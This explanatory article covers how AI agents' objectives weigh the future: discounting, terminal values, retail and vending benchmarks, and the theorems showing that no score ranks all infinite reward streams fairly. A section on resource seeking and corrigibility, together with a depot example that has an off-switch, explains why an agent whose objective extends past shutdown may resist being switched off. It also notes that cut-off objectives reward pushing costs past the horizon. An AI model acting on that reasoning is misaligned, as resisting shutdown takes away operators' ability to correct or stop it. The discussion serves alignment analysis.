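# Finite and infinite horizons in the long-run objectives of AI agents

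## What it means to give an AI agent an objective over time

An AI agent is a computer system that takes one action after another in pursuit of an objective. The objective is a rule for deciding which of two possible futures is better, and the agent picks the actions that seem likely to bring about the better one. For an agent that answers a single question, the rule can ignore time, because everything that matters happens at once. But when an agent runs for months, its actions have effects next week, next year and perhaps long after its owners have replaced it, so the rule has to specify how far into the future effects count and how to add up effects that arrive at different times. A *finite-horizon* objective counts effects only up to some point in time, while an *infinite-horizon* objective has no such cutoff. Engineers and economists have worked with both for decades. The choice also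 affects safety, because an agent whose objective reaches far into the future may have reasons to gather resources now and to keep people from switching it off.

In April 2026 the San Francisco startup Andon Labs announced that it had signed a three-year lease on a shop and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna's instructions were to use the space as it liked and make a profit. Luna picked the concept, set the prices, hired staff and commissioned a muralist. But the instructions set no period over which to measure profit. Over one month, the mural was probably a waste of money. Over three years, it might pay for itself. If the period never ends, the agent also has to consider renewing the lease and the value of the shop's reputation in 2040. A human manager would use common sense to choose a period, or ask, but someone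 who writes the objective as a formula has to specify how long profit counts.

### States, actions and streams

The usual model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, and the *actions* are what the agent can do in that state. The *transitions* are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A *reward* is a number, possibly negative, that scores what happens at a step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict what comes next. If it doesn't, the modeller has to add more information to the state.

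*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses an office robot as its example. At each step the robot can stay put, walk to the next room, pick up mail or deliver it, and new mail arrives in the mailroom with probability 0.2. The robot receives a reward of 10 at each step when no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and 0 otherwise. In one sample run, mail arrives immediately, and the robot picks it up, walks along the hallway to the user's office and delivers it. The rewards over the run's six steps are 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10.

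A *stream* is a sequence with one value for each time step. Choosing an objective over time means choosing how to score or rank streams.

A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and it is *stationary* if it depends only on the present state. Because the mail arrives by chance, a policy determines only how likely each stream is. The best policy has the highest average score, with each stream's score weighted by its probability.

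When an objective has a finite horizon, the best action can depend on how many steps remain. With one step left, the robot has no reason to fetch mail that it cannot deliver in time, although it would have fetched it an hour earlier in the same room with the same mail waiting. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) remark in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that an agent loses nothing by sticking to stationary policies, which holds for an objective that discounts forever but not always for one with a finite horizon. Boutilier and colleagues therefore let the policy depend on the step number as well as the state. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) includes the step number in the state, which is equivalent.

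### Four ways to score a stream

Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, counting from step 0. The simplest objective is the finite sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T$$

Here $T$ is the *horizon*, the last time step whose value counts. With $T = 5$ the robot's run scores 20. Whatever happens at step 6 has no weight, however good or terrible it is. (Belomestny and colleagues number their $H$ steps from 0 to $H-1$, so their $H$ is $T+1$. In small examples the difference of one can matter.)

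Dropping $T$ and adding forever does not work in general. An agent that earns 1 per step and an agent that earns 2 per step both end up with an infinite total, and the sum can no longer tell them apart. The most common repair is the discounted sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The *discount factor* γ reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, the robot's second reward of 10, which arrives at step 5, is worth about 5.9, and the six steps together are worth about 15.9. The total is finite as long as the rewards stay within fixed limits. Every step counts, so the horizon is technically infinite, but distant steps count so little that engineers speak of an "effective horizon".

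Boutilier and colleagues give two reasons for discounting, and add that a modeller should check whether either applies. The first is that a reward received today can be invested to earn more by tomorrow. The second is that the agent may break down. Suppose the robot values every step equally but has a probability of 1 − γ of failing permanently after each one. The probability that it still works at step $t$ is then $\gamma^t$, so its expected total reward is exactly the discounted sum. The line between finite and infinite horizons is therefore less sharp than the formulas suggest, because the same sum can describe an agent that cares about all of time but less about later steps, or one that cares equally about every step until it stops at some unknown time.

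The long-run average keeps the infinite horizon and does without the discount:

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

The long-run average reward treats all steps alike, but no finite stretch of steps affects it. An agent that wastes its first ten years scores the same as one that does not, if both then settle into equally good routines. This suits a machine that has already settled into a routine, but seems odd for most other purposes. No other formula will remove every oddity, because theorems on infinite streams show that no numerical score covering all of them can treat all steps alike and still rise with every improvement.

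The remaining option is to stop at $T$ and attach a *terminal value*, a score for the state of the world at the horizon that stands in for everything after it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t + F(s_{T+1})$$

where $s_{T+1}$ is the state that the last counted step leaves behind. If $F$ is zero, this is the finite sum again. If $F$ captured all later value perfectly, it would be an infinite-horizon objective under another name. In practice $F$ lies somewhere between, and a great deal depends on what its designer puts in. Boutilier and colleagues' own finite-horizon formula has a slot of this kind, since it adds one more reward for the state in which the process stops, although they fill the slot with ordinary reward and not with an estimate of the future.

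People who design tests for AI agents routinely make this choice. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. Unsold stock doesn't count, so the sensible plan for the final weeks is to stop ordering and sell what is left. *MerchantBench*, which simulates an online shop over 365 days, compares final net assets, which in ordinary accounting include unsold stock and so give it a crude terminal value.

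A very short horizon can reverse a ranking. In late November 2026 Andon Labs had three AI models run five real businesses each, with 1,000 dollars per business, and ranked the models by average profit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all fifteen businesses lost money and that the winner, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had not made a single sale. It spent little on advertising and lost only 89 dollars per business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page shows the same pattern in individual businesses. Exhibit Volume sold nothing and lost 18 dollars, while Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost 177. A business that spent nothing would have beaten all fifteen. The advertising might have brought in customers by January, or it might just have been bad advertising, and 77 hours of results cannot show which.

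Some tasks end when the agent reaches a goal. If the agent earns its reward on arrival and nothing afterwards, the total reward stays finite even without a discount or a fixed end date. Boutilier and colleagues note that researchers sometimes call these *indefinite-horizon* problems, because the agent will stop after a finite number of steps but the number isn't known in advance. "Fix this program" is a task of this kind, while "Run this shop" has no goal that would end it.

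### Four things called a horizon

So far, "horizon" has meant how far into the future the objective extends. Writers on AI also use the word for three other lengths of time, and confusing these meanings leads to errors, such as concluding that an agent that can do longer tasks must care about a longer future.

One of these is planning depth, the number of steps ahead for which an agent works out consequences before it acts. A chess program's objective depends on the end of the game, perhaps sixty moves away, but the program searches only a limited number of moves ahead and relies on an estimate for the rest. An agent can also act well over time without looking ahead at all, since training can shape a quick reaction through rewards that came much later.

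Developers usually train agents in *episodes*, bounded runs after which the rewards are totalled and the task restarts. Belomestny and colleagues call the number of steps in an episode the "horizon length". A developer might train an agent on hour-long episodes and then run it for a year. The episode length does not by itself determine what the agent will pursue once it is in use.

The sense of "horizon" most common in the news comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR estimates human times for over a hundred tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures, and finds the point where the curve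 crosses 50%. The result is closer to a measure of difficulty than of duration, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR is explicit that it is not how long the agent can act on its own. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

These task lengths are growing quickly (see METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures don't measure the models' objectives. An agent that can do a week's work may have an objective that ends tonight, such as fixing one bug by this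 evening.

Luna shows the opposite mismatch, because its job lasts for years but it lost track of its own decisions within months. Its shop has a three-year lease, and it was still managing the shop in August 2026. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna decided that month to fire an employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna had forgotten a rule it had written itself, and that someone had to remind it.

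Backlund and Petersson (2025) built *Vending-Bench*, the predecessor of the vending machine test, to study this weakness. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees are each easy for a language model, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and models often lost coherence along the way. Models still fall short on some long tasks. In *MerchantBench*'s 48 runs with eight models, the best configuration ended the year with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

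### Gathering resources and accepting shutdown

*Resource seeking* means gaining money, computing power, influence or options because they help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a wide range of AI systems would tend to do this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the idea in 2012, arguing that some intermediate aims raise the chances of achieving many different final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money is useful for many ends but denies that we can infer much about behaviour from this. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The horizon matters because gathering resources takes time. An agent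 that does so today gives up other things it could have done, and whether that is worth it depends on how much of the future still counts.

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, including shutdown, without resisting or manipulating the people who give it. Nate Soares and colleagues brought the term into the technical literature in *Corrigibility* (2015). They asked that the agent not deceive its programmers and that any new system it builds be corrigible too. An agent normally collects no reward once it is off, so if its objective counts steps after shutdown, it has some reason to keep running. An agent can lack this reason at one moment and still not be corrigible. For example, if its objective ends on Friday, it may accept shutdown on Saturday but resist it on Thursday.

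### A depot with an off switch

A small invented example shows both behaviours. An agent runs a depot and earns 1 unit of reward per step, starting at step 0. Alternatively, it can spend steps 0 to 9 expanding the depot and earning nothing, then earn 2 units per step from step 10 onwards.

The depot's operators may switch the agent off at step 20. If they do, every reward from that step onward is zero, whether or not the agent has expanded. Nothing else in the example changes over time, and the extra capacity is useful only for increasing the agent's reward. Whether the agent should expand, and whether it would gain anything by preventing the shutdown, depends on its objective, which the example does not specify.

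## Why no single score can rank all infinite futures fairly

The depot's operators might want an objective that counts every improvement and does not favour one step over another just because of when it occurs. Adding up the rewards satisfies both requirements if the depot will run for a known number of steps, but no numerical score satisfies both if it may run forever.

Economists proved this while studying how to weigh the welfare of successive generations, so they write about generations and utility where an engineer would write about steps and reward. The mathematics is the same. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, notes that his results also apply to a single perfectly patient agent, meaning one that doesn't care in which order its payoffs arrive.

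### The two conditions

Let $x = (x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$ and $y = (y_0, y_1, y_2, \dots)$ be two streams, and write $x \succ y$ for "x ranks above y". The *Pareto* condition requires that a stream which is better at some step and worse at none must rank higher:

$$x_t \ge y_t \text{ for every } t, \text{ and } x_t > y_t \text{ for some } t \;\Rightarrow\; x \succ y$$

*Anonymity* requires that swapping the values of two steps leaves a stream's rank unchanged. With $\sim$ for "ranks level with":

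$$(\dots, x_s, \dots, x_t, \dots) \sim (\dots, x_t, \dots, x_s, \dots)$$

Several swaps in a row produce any rearrangement of finitely many steps, so anonymity covers all of those too.

On streams of a fixed finite length, the plain sum satisfies both conditions, because raising one term raises the total and reordering the terms doesn't change it. If every reward is 0 or 1, only the sum's ranking satisfies both. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, notes that the two conditions together amount to counting the ones. Swaps can move each stream's ones to the front without changing its rank, and the stream with more ones then has at least as high a reward at every step and a higher reward at some.

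With a wider range of rewards, the conditions require little. Lauwers considers two streams of length $n$ whose values are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Pareto alone ranks the pair with probability $2^{1-n}$, and the two conditions together rank it with probability $2/(n+1)$. For six steps, that is about 3% and 29%. For a year of daily rewards, the two together rank only about one pair in 180. The designer can rank the rest as they like, so the conditions are easy to satisfy on finite streams.

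Anonymity has to be limited for infinite streams. The stream 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … contains infinitely many zeros and ones, so rearranging infinitely many of its steps can produce 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which differs from the original only in having a 1 at step 0. Pareto ranks the new stream higher, so anonymity under every infinite rearrangement would contradict Pareto. Lauwers shows that the safe rearrangements are those that split into separate finite groups, such as swapping step 0 with step 1, step 2 with step 3, and so on. The theorems below need only swaps of two steps, so they don't rely on an extreme idea of fairness.

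### Diamond: small changes and large verdicts

The economist Peter Diamond proved the first impossibility theorem in 1965. As *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation of Infinite Utility* (Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues, 2006) states it, no complete and consistent ranking of infinite streams satisfies Pareto, anonymity and *continuity*. Continuity means that if one stream is strictly better than another, every stream close enough to the better one is also better than the other. Two streams are close if the largest gap between them at any single step is small.

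An example shows how Pareto, anonymity and continuity conflict. The stream $x$ starts with 0 and continues with blocks of ever finer fractions, first 1, then 1/2 and 1, then 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and so on. The stream $y$ is the same except that it starts with 1, so by Pareto it ranks above $x$. The block of hundredths in $x$ runs 0.01, 0.02, … up to 1. We can move its final 1 to the start of the stream, put the opening 0 where 0.01 was, and shift the block's other entries one place later. This rearranges only 101 steps, so by anonymity the result is exactly as good as $x$. It matches $y$ everywhere except inside the block, where the two differ by 0.01 at each step. Using the block of millionths instead would reduce the gap to a millionth. Streams no better than $x$ therefore come arbitrarily close to $y$, although $y$ is strictly better than $x$, which violates continuity.

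Engineers have good reason to want continuity, because they measure rewards with small errors, and without continuity even the tiniest errors could reverse a clear verdict. But the theorem depends on how one measures closeness. *Ordering infinite utility streams* (Alcantud, 2012) lists five candidate measures. Economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson's measure adds up the gaps over all steps and caps the total at 1. The hundred gaps of 0.01 add up to 1, and so do the million gaps of a millionth, so the rearranged streams never get any closer to $y$. Under this measure Diamond's impossibility disappears. Svensson himself remarked that a continuity condition on infinite streams is partly a value judgement. The example supports this, since someone has to decide whether a million tiny losses are a small change or a large one.

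### Svensson: a ranking without a formula

In 1980 Svensson proved that complete rankings satisfying Pareto and anonymity exist. His argument starts with the comparisons that the two conditions force. Stream $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$ if we can rearrange finitely many steps of $y$ so that it is no better than $x$ at any step. This leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose one agent earns 1 on every even step and nothing on odd steps, while another does the reverse. No finite number of swaps can make one stream at least as good as the other at every step, so the two conditions don't determine which agent does better.

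To fill the gaps, Svensson used a lemma that the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930. It guarantees that any consistent but incomplete ranking can be extended to a complete one that keeps all the original strict comparisons. The extended ranking still meets both conditions. But the lemma gives no way to find such a ranking. It rests on the *axiom of choice*, the principle that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function selecting one member from each, even when no rule determines which member to select. An engineer therefore can't use Svensson's proof to compare the even-step and odd-step agents, and different extensions rank them differently.

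### Basu and Mitra: running out of numbers

A ranking only determines which of two streams is better. A *score* assigns each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. AI engineers usually want a score, because a learning algorithm needs a quantity to increase. Every score yields a ranking, but some rankings don't come from any score. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no score on infinite streams satisfies both Pareto and anonymity, even if the score needn't be continuous and the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. So no ranking of Svensson's kind comes from a score.

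Their proof, which Alcantud outlines, supposes that such a score $W$ exists and then shows that its values cannot all fit on the real line. It starts from a list of fractions. Those between 0 and 1 are enough, in the order 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on. Every fraction between 0 and 1 appears on the list, and each belongs to its own time step, 1/2 to step 0, 1/3 to step 1 and so on.

Now choose any real number $z$ between 0 and 1. The stream $a(z)$ has a 1 at each step whose fraction is smaller than $z$, and a 0 at every other step. The stream $b(z)$ is the same except that the first 0 becomes a 1. Here are the opening steps for $z = 0.3$, with $a(0.45)$ for comparison:

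| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| $a(0.3)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b(0.3)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b(0.3)$, steps 0 and 1 swapped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a(0.45)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Since $b(z)$ improves on $a(z)$ at one step, $W(b(z)) > W(a(z))$ by Pareto. Every $z$ therefore has a nonempty interval $I(z)$ on the number line, from $W(a(z))$ to $W(b(z))$.

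The next step shows that the intervals for two different numbers never overlap. Take $z < t$. Infinitely many fractions lie between $z$ and $t$, so $a(t)$ has all the ones of $a(z)$ and infinitely many more. The stream $b(z)$ has just one more than $a(z)$. If $a(t)$ also has a 1 at that step, then $a(t)$ is nowhere worse than $b(z)$ and better at many steps, and Pareto puts it higher. If $a(t)$ has a 0 there, as at step 0 in the table, anonymity comes in. Swap the extra 1 in $b(z)$ with a 0 at some step where $a(t)$ has a 1 and $a(z)$ doesn't. In the table this means swapping steps 0 and 1. The swap leaves the score unchanged, and afterwards $a(t)$ is nowhere worse and often better, for example at step 6. Either way,

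$$W(a(z)) < W(b(z)) < W(a(t)) < W(b(t))$$

and so $I(z)$ lies entirely below $I(t)$.

Every interval on the number line, however short, contains a fraction. If we pick one from each $I(z)$, the chosen fractions are all different because the intervals don't overlap. This pairs every real number between 0 and 1 with a different fraction. But the fractions are *countable*, meaning that they can be put in a single infinite list, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot. The score $W$ therefore cannot exist.

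The argument holds even when rewards are bounded and totals are finite, so capping the rewards doesn't help, and neither does a cleverer formula. However, it requires uncountably many reward streams, far more than anyone could describe in words or code.

Replacing Pareto with a condition that may ignore improvements at finitely many steps doesn't remove the impossibility either, as Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009) showed in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*. Basu and Mitra found in 2007 that a score does exist if it only has to rise whenever exactly one step improves. One can build it by sorting the streams into families whose members agree from some step onwards, choosing one representative from each family, and scoring every stream by its total difference from its family's representative. The total is always finite and doesn't depend on order. But the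 representatives are unrelated to one another, so some improvements at infinitely many steps lower the score. Alcantud calls the result useless, for that reason and because choosing the representatives requires the axiom of choice.

### Zame and Lauwers: rankings that nobody can write down

A program that compares two reward streams directly, without scoring each one, also fails if it reads the rewards one by one and answers in finite time, because it stops reading at some point and misses any improvement after that. Zame's theorem also excludes formulas that no computer could finish evaluating, such as those that take limits over all time.

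He considers streams whose values fall at random between 0 and 1, and asks whether a complete ranking that satisfies anonymity and a weak version of Pareto can be *measurable*, meaning that "the first stream beats the second" has a definite probability. Rankings that come from ordinary formulas are measurable. Suppose a ranking that satisfies these conditions were measurable too. Anonymity means that reordering finitely many steps never changes how two streams compare, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, "the first beats the second" has probability 0 or 1. It can't have probability 1, since by symmetry "the second beats the first" would have probability 1 as well. Both therefore have probability 0, so almost all pairs are ties, and some stream $x^*$ ties with almost every other stream.

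Zame then takes the streams whose values stay below 1 by at least a set margin at each step, with the margins shrinking so fast that more than half of all streams qualify. He raises each value by half that step's margin. Each raised stream is better than its original at every step, so it must rank above it. Since almost all the originals tie with $x^*$, almost all the raised streams must rank above $x^*$. But the raised streams also make up more than half of all streams, and almost every stream was supposed to tie with $x^*$. This contradiction shows that no such ranking is measurable.

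Most of economics and classical analysis doesn't need the full axiom of choice. It needs only a weaker principle, *dependent choice*, which permits an infinite sequence of choices made one after another. In 1970 the logician Robert Solovay built a mathematical universe in which dependent choice holds and every set of real numbers is measurable. Rankings of Svensson's kind don't exist in that universe, so nobody can prove that they exist from dependent choice alone. Zame also shows that nobody can write down a definition and prove, from the standard axioms, that it picks out a ranking with the required properties, so an engineer has no such definition to program.

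Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached the same conclusion with a different proof, which works for streams of zeros and ones. In the proof, two crews work alternate shifts, changing over on each date in an infinite list. Each crew's stream has a 1 whenever that crew is working and a 0 otherwise. The list belongs to a collection if the ranking places the second crew's stream above the first's. Given any infinite list of dates, we can delete some dates to get a list that belongs to the collection, or delete others to get one that doesn't. For example, deleting only the first date swaps the crews' roles, which reverses any ranking in the second crew's favour. Such a collection is called *non-Ramsey*, and producing one requires the axiom of choice. A ranking that satisfies Pareto and anonymity must therefore either leave some pairs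 unranked or lack an explicit description.

Zame wrongly claimed in his Theorem 1 that any ranking which treats steps alike must leave almost all pairs without a strict verdict. In *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) slightly changed Svensson's construction to produce a counterexample, a complete ranking that satisfies both conditions and strictly ranks almost every pair. Zame's proof added up two sets in a way that is valid only for measurable sets. His other theorems use the result only where measurability holds, so they stand. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the error and adds that even the full axiom of choice cannot prove that such rankings exist, although Svensson used that axiom to prove they do. Decisive, even-handed rankings therefore exist, given the axiom of choice, but nobody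 can specify one.

Using larger numbers runs into the same obstacle. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) assigns infinite sums values among the *hyperreals*, an extension of the real numbers that includes infinitely many different infinite quantities. Earning 1 per step then totals ω and earning 2 per step totals 2ω, so the second correctly ranks higher. Swapping two steps doesn't change the total, and any improvement raises it, so both conditions hold. But building the hyperreals requires deciding which sets of step numbers count as "large", and no finite description can settle all those decisions. Counting from step 0, the even-step agent is ahead of the odd-step agent after one step, level after two, ahead after three, and so on. Whether its total is larger or only equal depends on whether the odd or the even step counts are chosen as the large set. Ord prefers to call such comparisons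 indeterminate, which avoids an arbitrary choice but leaves the ranking incomplete.

### What weaker conditions allow

A score can exist if the designer requires only *weak Pareto*, under which a stream must rank higher only if it is better at every step. If the rewards are whole numbers (1, 2, 3, …), the lowest reward in the stream is a score that satisfies both weak Pareto and anonymity, because improving every step raises the lowest reward and reordering the steps doesn't change it. With fractional rewards, this score fails weak Pareto. The streams 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, … both approach zero, so the worst-case score is zero for both, even though the first is twice as large at every step.

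Whether a score can exist depends on which rewards are possible. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) answer this for a slightly stronger condition, which applies when a stream is nowhere worse and is strictly better at all but finitely many steps. A score that satisfies this condition and anonymity exists exactly when every non-empty set of possible rewards has a smallest or a largest member. The numbers 1, 2, 3, … pass this test. The set of all whole numbers, positive and negative, fails because it has neither a smallest nor a largest member. The range from 0 to 1 also fails, because the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 have neither. A shop that counts profit in whole cents passes exactly when its possible losses or its possible gains are limited. Dubey and Laguzzi also show that where the test fails, every complete ranking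 that meets the two conditions is non-constructive, so no usable ranking exists where a score is impossible.

Their score for the rewards 1, 2, 3, … is based on a comparison between streams. The stream with fewer steps of reward 1 is better. If two streams are level, the one with fewer steps of reward 2 is better, and so on up, but the comparison stops at the first reward that occurs infinitely often. To turn this comparison into a number, they list benchmark profiles and add $2^{-s}$ for each benchmark $s$ that the stream matches or beats. This score can exist, unlike Basu and Mitra's $W$, because a countable list of benchmarks is enough to separate every pair of streams that the comparison distinguishes.

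This score has a considerable drawback. A business that earns 1 and 2 on alternate days forever gets the same score as one that earns 1 and 100, because both earn 1 on infinitely many days and the comparison stops there. An agent with this objective would care about avoiding bad days, but if it couldn't avoid them forever, it would not care how good the other days were.

An earlier formula, which Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra published in 2011, takes a weighted average of a stream's lower and upper limits. It has a different fault, which Dubey and Laguzzi illustrate with two streams that both start at 1/2:

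$$x = \tfrac12, \tfrac23, \tfrac34, \dots \qquad y = \tfrac12, \tfrac34, \tfrac45, \dots$$

Both have a lower limit of 1/2 and an upper limit of 1, so they tie. Once the shared first step of 1/2 has passed, the lower limits are 2/3 for $x$ and 3/4 for $y$, so $y$ is ahead. An agent that had picked $x$ as equally good would regret it after one step, even though nothing unexpected had happened. The newer score avoids this because removing a shared first step never changes its rankings.

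Pivato and Fleurbaey's survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024) describes similar impossibilities for rankings that must favour equality between steps, so the conflict doesn't depend on anonymity. For example, Hara and colleagues require that moving some reward from a richer step to a poorer one is an improvement, as long as the poorer step doesn't overtake the richer. No ranking without cycles, even an incomplete one, can satisfy this requirement together with weak Pareto and a one-sided form of continuity. So a designer who wants steady performance over time meets much the same difficulty as one who wants impartiality. The survey also covers positive results, including core relations, which any acceptable ranking must agree with; overtaking rules, which compare running totals; and criteria based on averages, hyperreal numbers or the worst-off.

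### Testing the scores an AI agent might get

Since no score passes both tests on all infinite streams, each of the usual objectives for an AI agent must fail at least one:

| Score | Anonymity | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Fails: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 1 at step 0 but only 0.37 at step 100 | Holds |
| Long-run average | Holds | Fails: improvements at finitely many steps have no effect |
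| Undiscounted infinite sum | Holds | Fails: 1 per step and 2 per step both total infinity |
| Lowest reward at any step | Holds | Fails: improvements at other steps have no effect |
| Sum up to step $T$, in a world that continues | Fails: a reward moved from $T$ to $T+1$ disappears | Fails: improvements after $T$ have no effect |

The theorem guarantees a failure but doesn't limit its size. Under a discounted sum, neighbouring steps have almost the same weight, but the weights of steps far apart can differ enormously. In Alcantud's example, with a discount factor γ of 0.95, a stream of fourteen ones followed by zeros forever beats a stream of fourteen zeros followed by ones forever, by about 10.2 to 9.8. For a depot with daily steps, two good weeks would outweigh an endless run of good days after them. Reading γ as the chance of surviving each step would justify this, but only if γ reflects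 the actual risk of breakdown, and engineers often choose it for convenience.

The long-run average fails even weak Pareto, which is a worse problem than the table suggests. An agent that earns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on does better at every step than an agent that earns nothing, yet both average zero in the long run. The long-run average also leaves some streams without a score. If an agent alternates between spells of earning 1 and spells of earning 0, each twice as long as the one before, its running average swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

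The plain sum satisfies both conditions for tasks that end, such as repairing a program, because their streams are zero from some step onwards. The difficulty arises with streams that continue to have value forever.

The cut-off sum is the only score in the table that fails both tests. Suppose the office robot's run, with rewards of 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, continues with a reward of 0 at step 6. With $T = 5$ the score is 20. If the rewards at steps 5 and 6 are swapped, the second 10 arrives one step later and the score drops to 10. Delaying a cost past the cut-off raises the score instead. If Luna's objective counted profit only until the lease ends, postponing a bill from the last day to the day after would raise its score by the full amount of the bill, though nobody would be better off. A discounted objective also rewards postponing a bill, but a one-step delay at γ = 0.99 saves only 1% of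 it.

A terminal value can repair only some of this, by penalizing the agent at the horizon for problems it leaves for later. If the terminal value increased with every later improvement and treated all later steps alike, it would be a real-valued score on infinite streams that satisfies Pareto and anonymity, and Basu and Mitra proved that no such score exists. Whoever writes the terminal value therefore has to decide which later effects to ignore or count for less.

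If the streams are all identical after step $T$, the cut-off sum ranks them fairly, because it counts every improvement at stake and treats all the relevant steps alike. The same is true if the world ends at $T$. Otherwise the finite horizon avoids the theorem only by leaving the later steps out of the comparison. In the discussion below *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a reader objects that infinite streams are irrelevant because life will very probably end after some finite time. The reply is that expecting life to end at $T$ is different from thinking it doesn't matter whether it does, and a score that stops at $T$ gives no weight to whether life continues.

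## Rules that can still rank the futures an agent can bring about

The impossibility theorems are about rankings of every conceivable stream, including streams with no pattern. An agent only has to compare the streams that its own policies can produce. If those are orderly enough, some rule may rank all of them and still satisfy both Pareto and anonymity. The forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* argues that a decision-maker may never need to rank anything else. The post relies on a theorem from Adam Jonsson's *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (2020).

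### One choice under five rules

Jonsson works through an example in which an agent makes a single choice and afterwards collects 0 and 2 on alternate steps forever. It can take a reward of 2 and enter the cycle at once, or take a reward of $c$ and enter the cycle one step later:

$$u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, \dots) \qquad v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, \dots)$$

So $v$ is $u$ delayed by one step, with $c$ to compensate for the delay. How large must $c$ be to make the delay worthwhile?

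Under the long-run average, $c$ makes no difference, because both streams average 1 whatever its value.

*Overtaking* compares running totals. Write $D_n$ for the total of $u$ over the first $n$ steps minus the total of $v$. Then $u$ ranks at least as high as $v$ if

$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} D_n \ge 0$$

where the lower limit, lim inf, is the lowest level that $D_n$ keeps approaching however far along one looks. In the example $D_n$ alternates between $2 - c$ and $-c$. If $c$ lies between 0 and 2, one of these is positive and the other negative, so the lead changes hands at every step and neither stream ranks above the other.

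*Average overtaking*, which Arthur Veinott introduced in 1966, smooths out the alternation by averaging the running totals:

$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_n}{n} \ge 0$$

Here the average tends to $1 - c$, so $u$ ranks higher exactly when $c$ is below 1.

The statistician David Blackwell had taken another route in 1962. His *1-optimality* compares discounted sums and lets the discount factor approach 1:

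$$\liminf_{\gamma \to 1} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (u_t - v_t) \ge 0$$

In the example the sum is $2/(1+\gamma) - c$, which also tends to $1 - c$ as γ tends to 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) study the same rule as a way to weigh the welfare of generations in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, and call it limit-discounted utilitarianism. Any fixed γ below 1 gives early steps more weight, but this difference vanishes in the limit. Swapping two steps therefore leaves a stream's rank unchanged, while improving even one step still raises it.

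*Blackwell optimality* is slightly stricter than 1-optimality. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) defines a policy as Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ above some threshold below 1. When $c$ is exactly 1, the discounted sum favours $u$ at every γ below 1, by an amount that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Only $u$ is therefore Blackwell optimal, although 1-optimality ranks the two streams equally.

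| Rule | Verdict on $u$ and $v$ |
|---|---|
| Long-run average | Level, whatever $c$ is |
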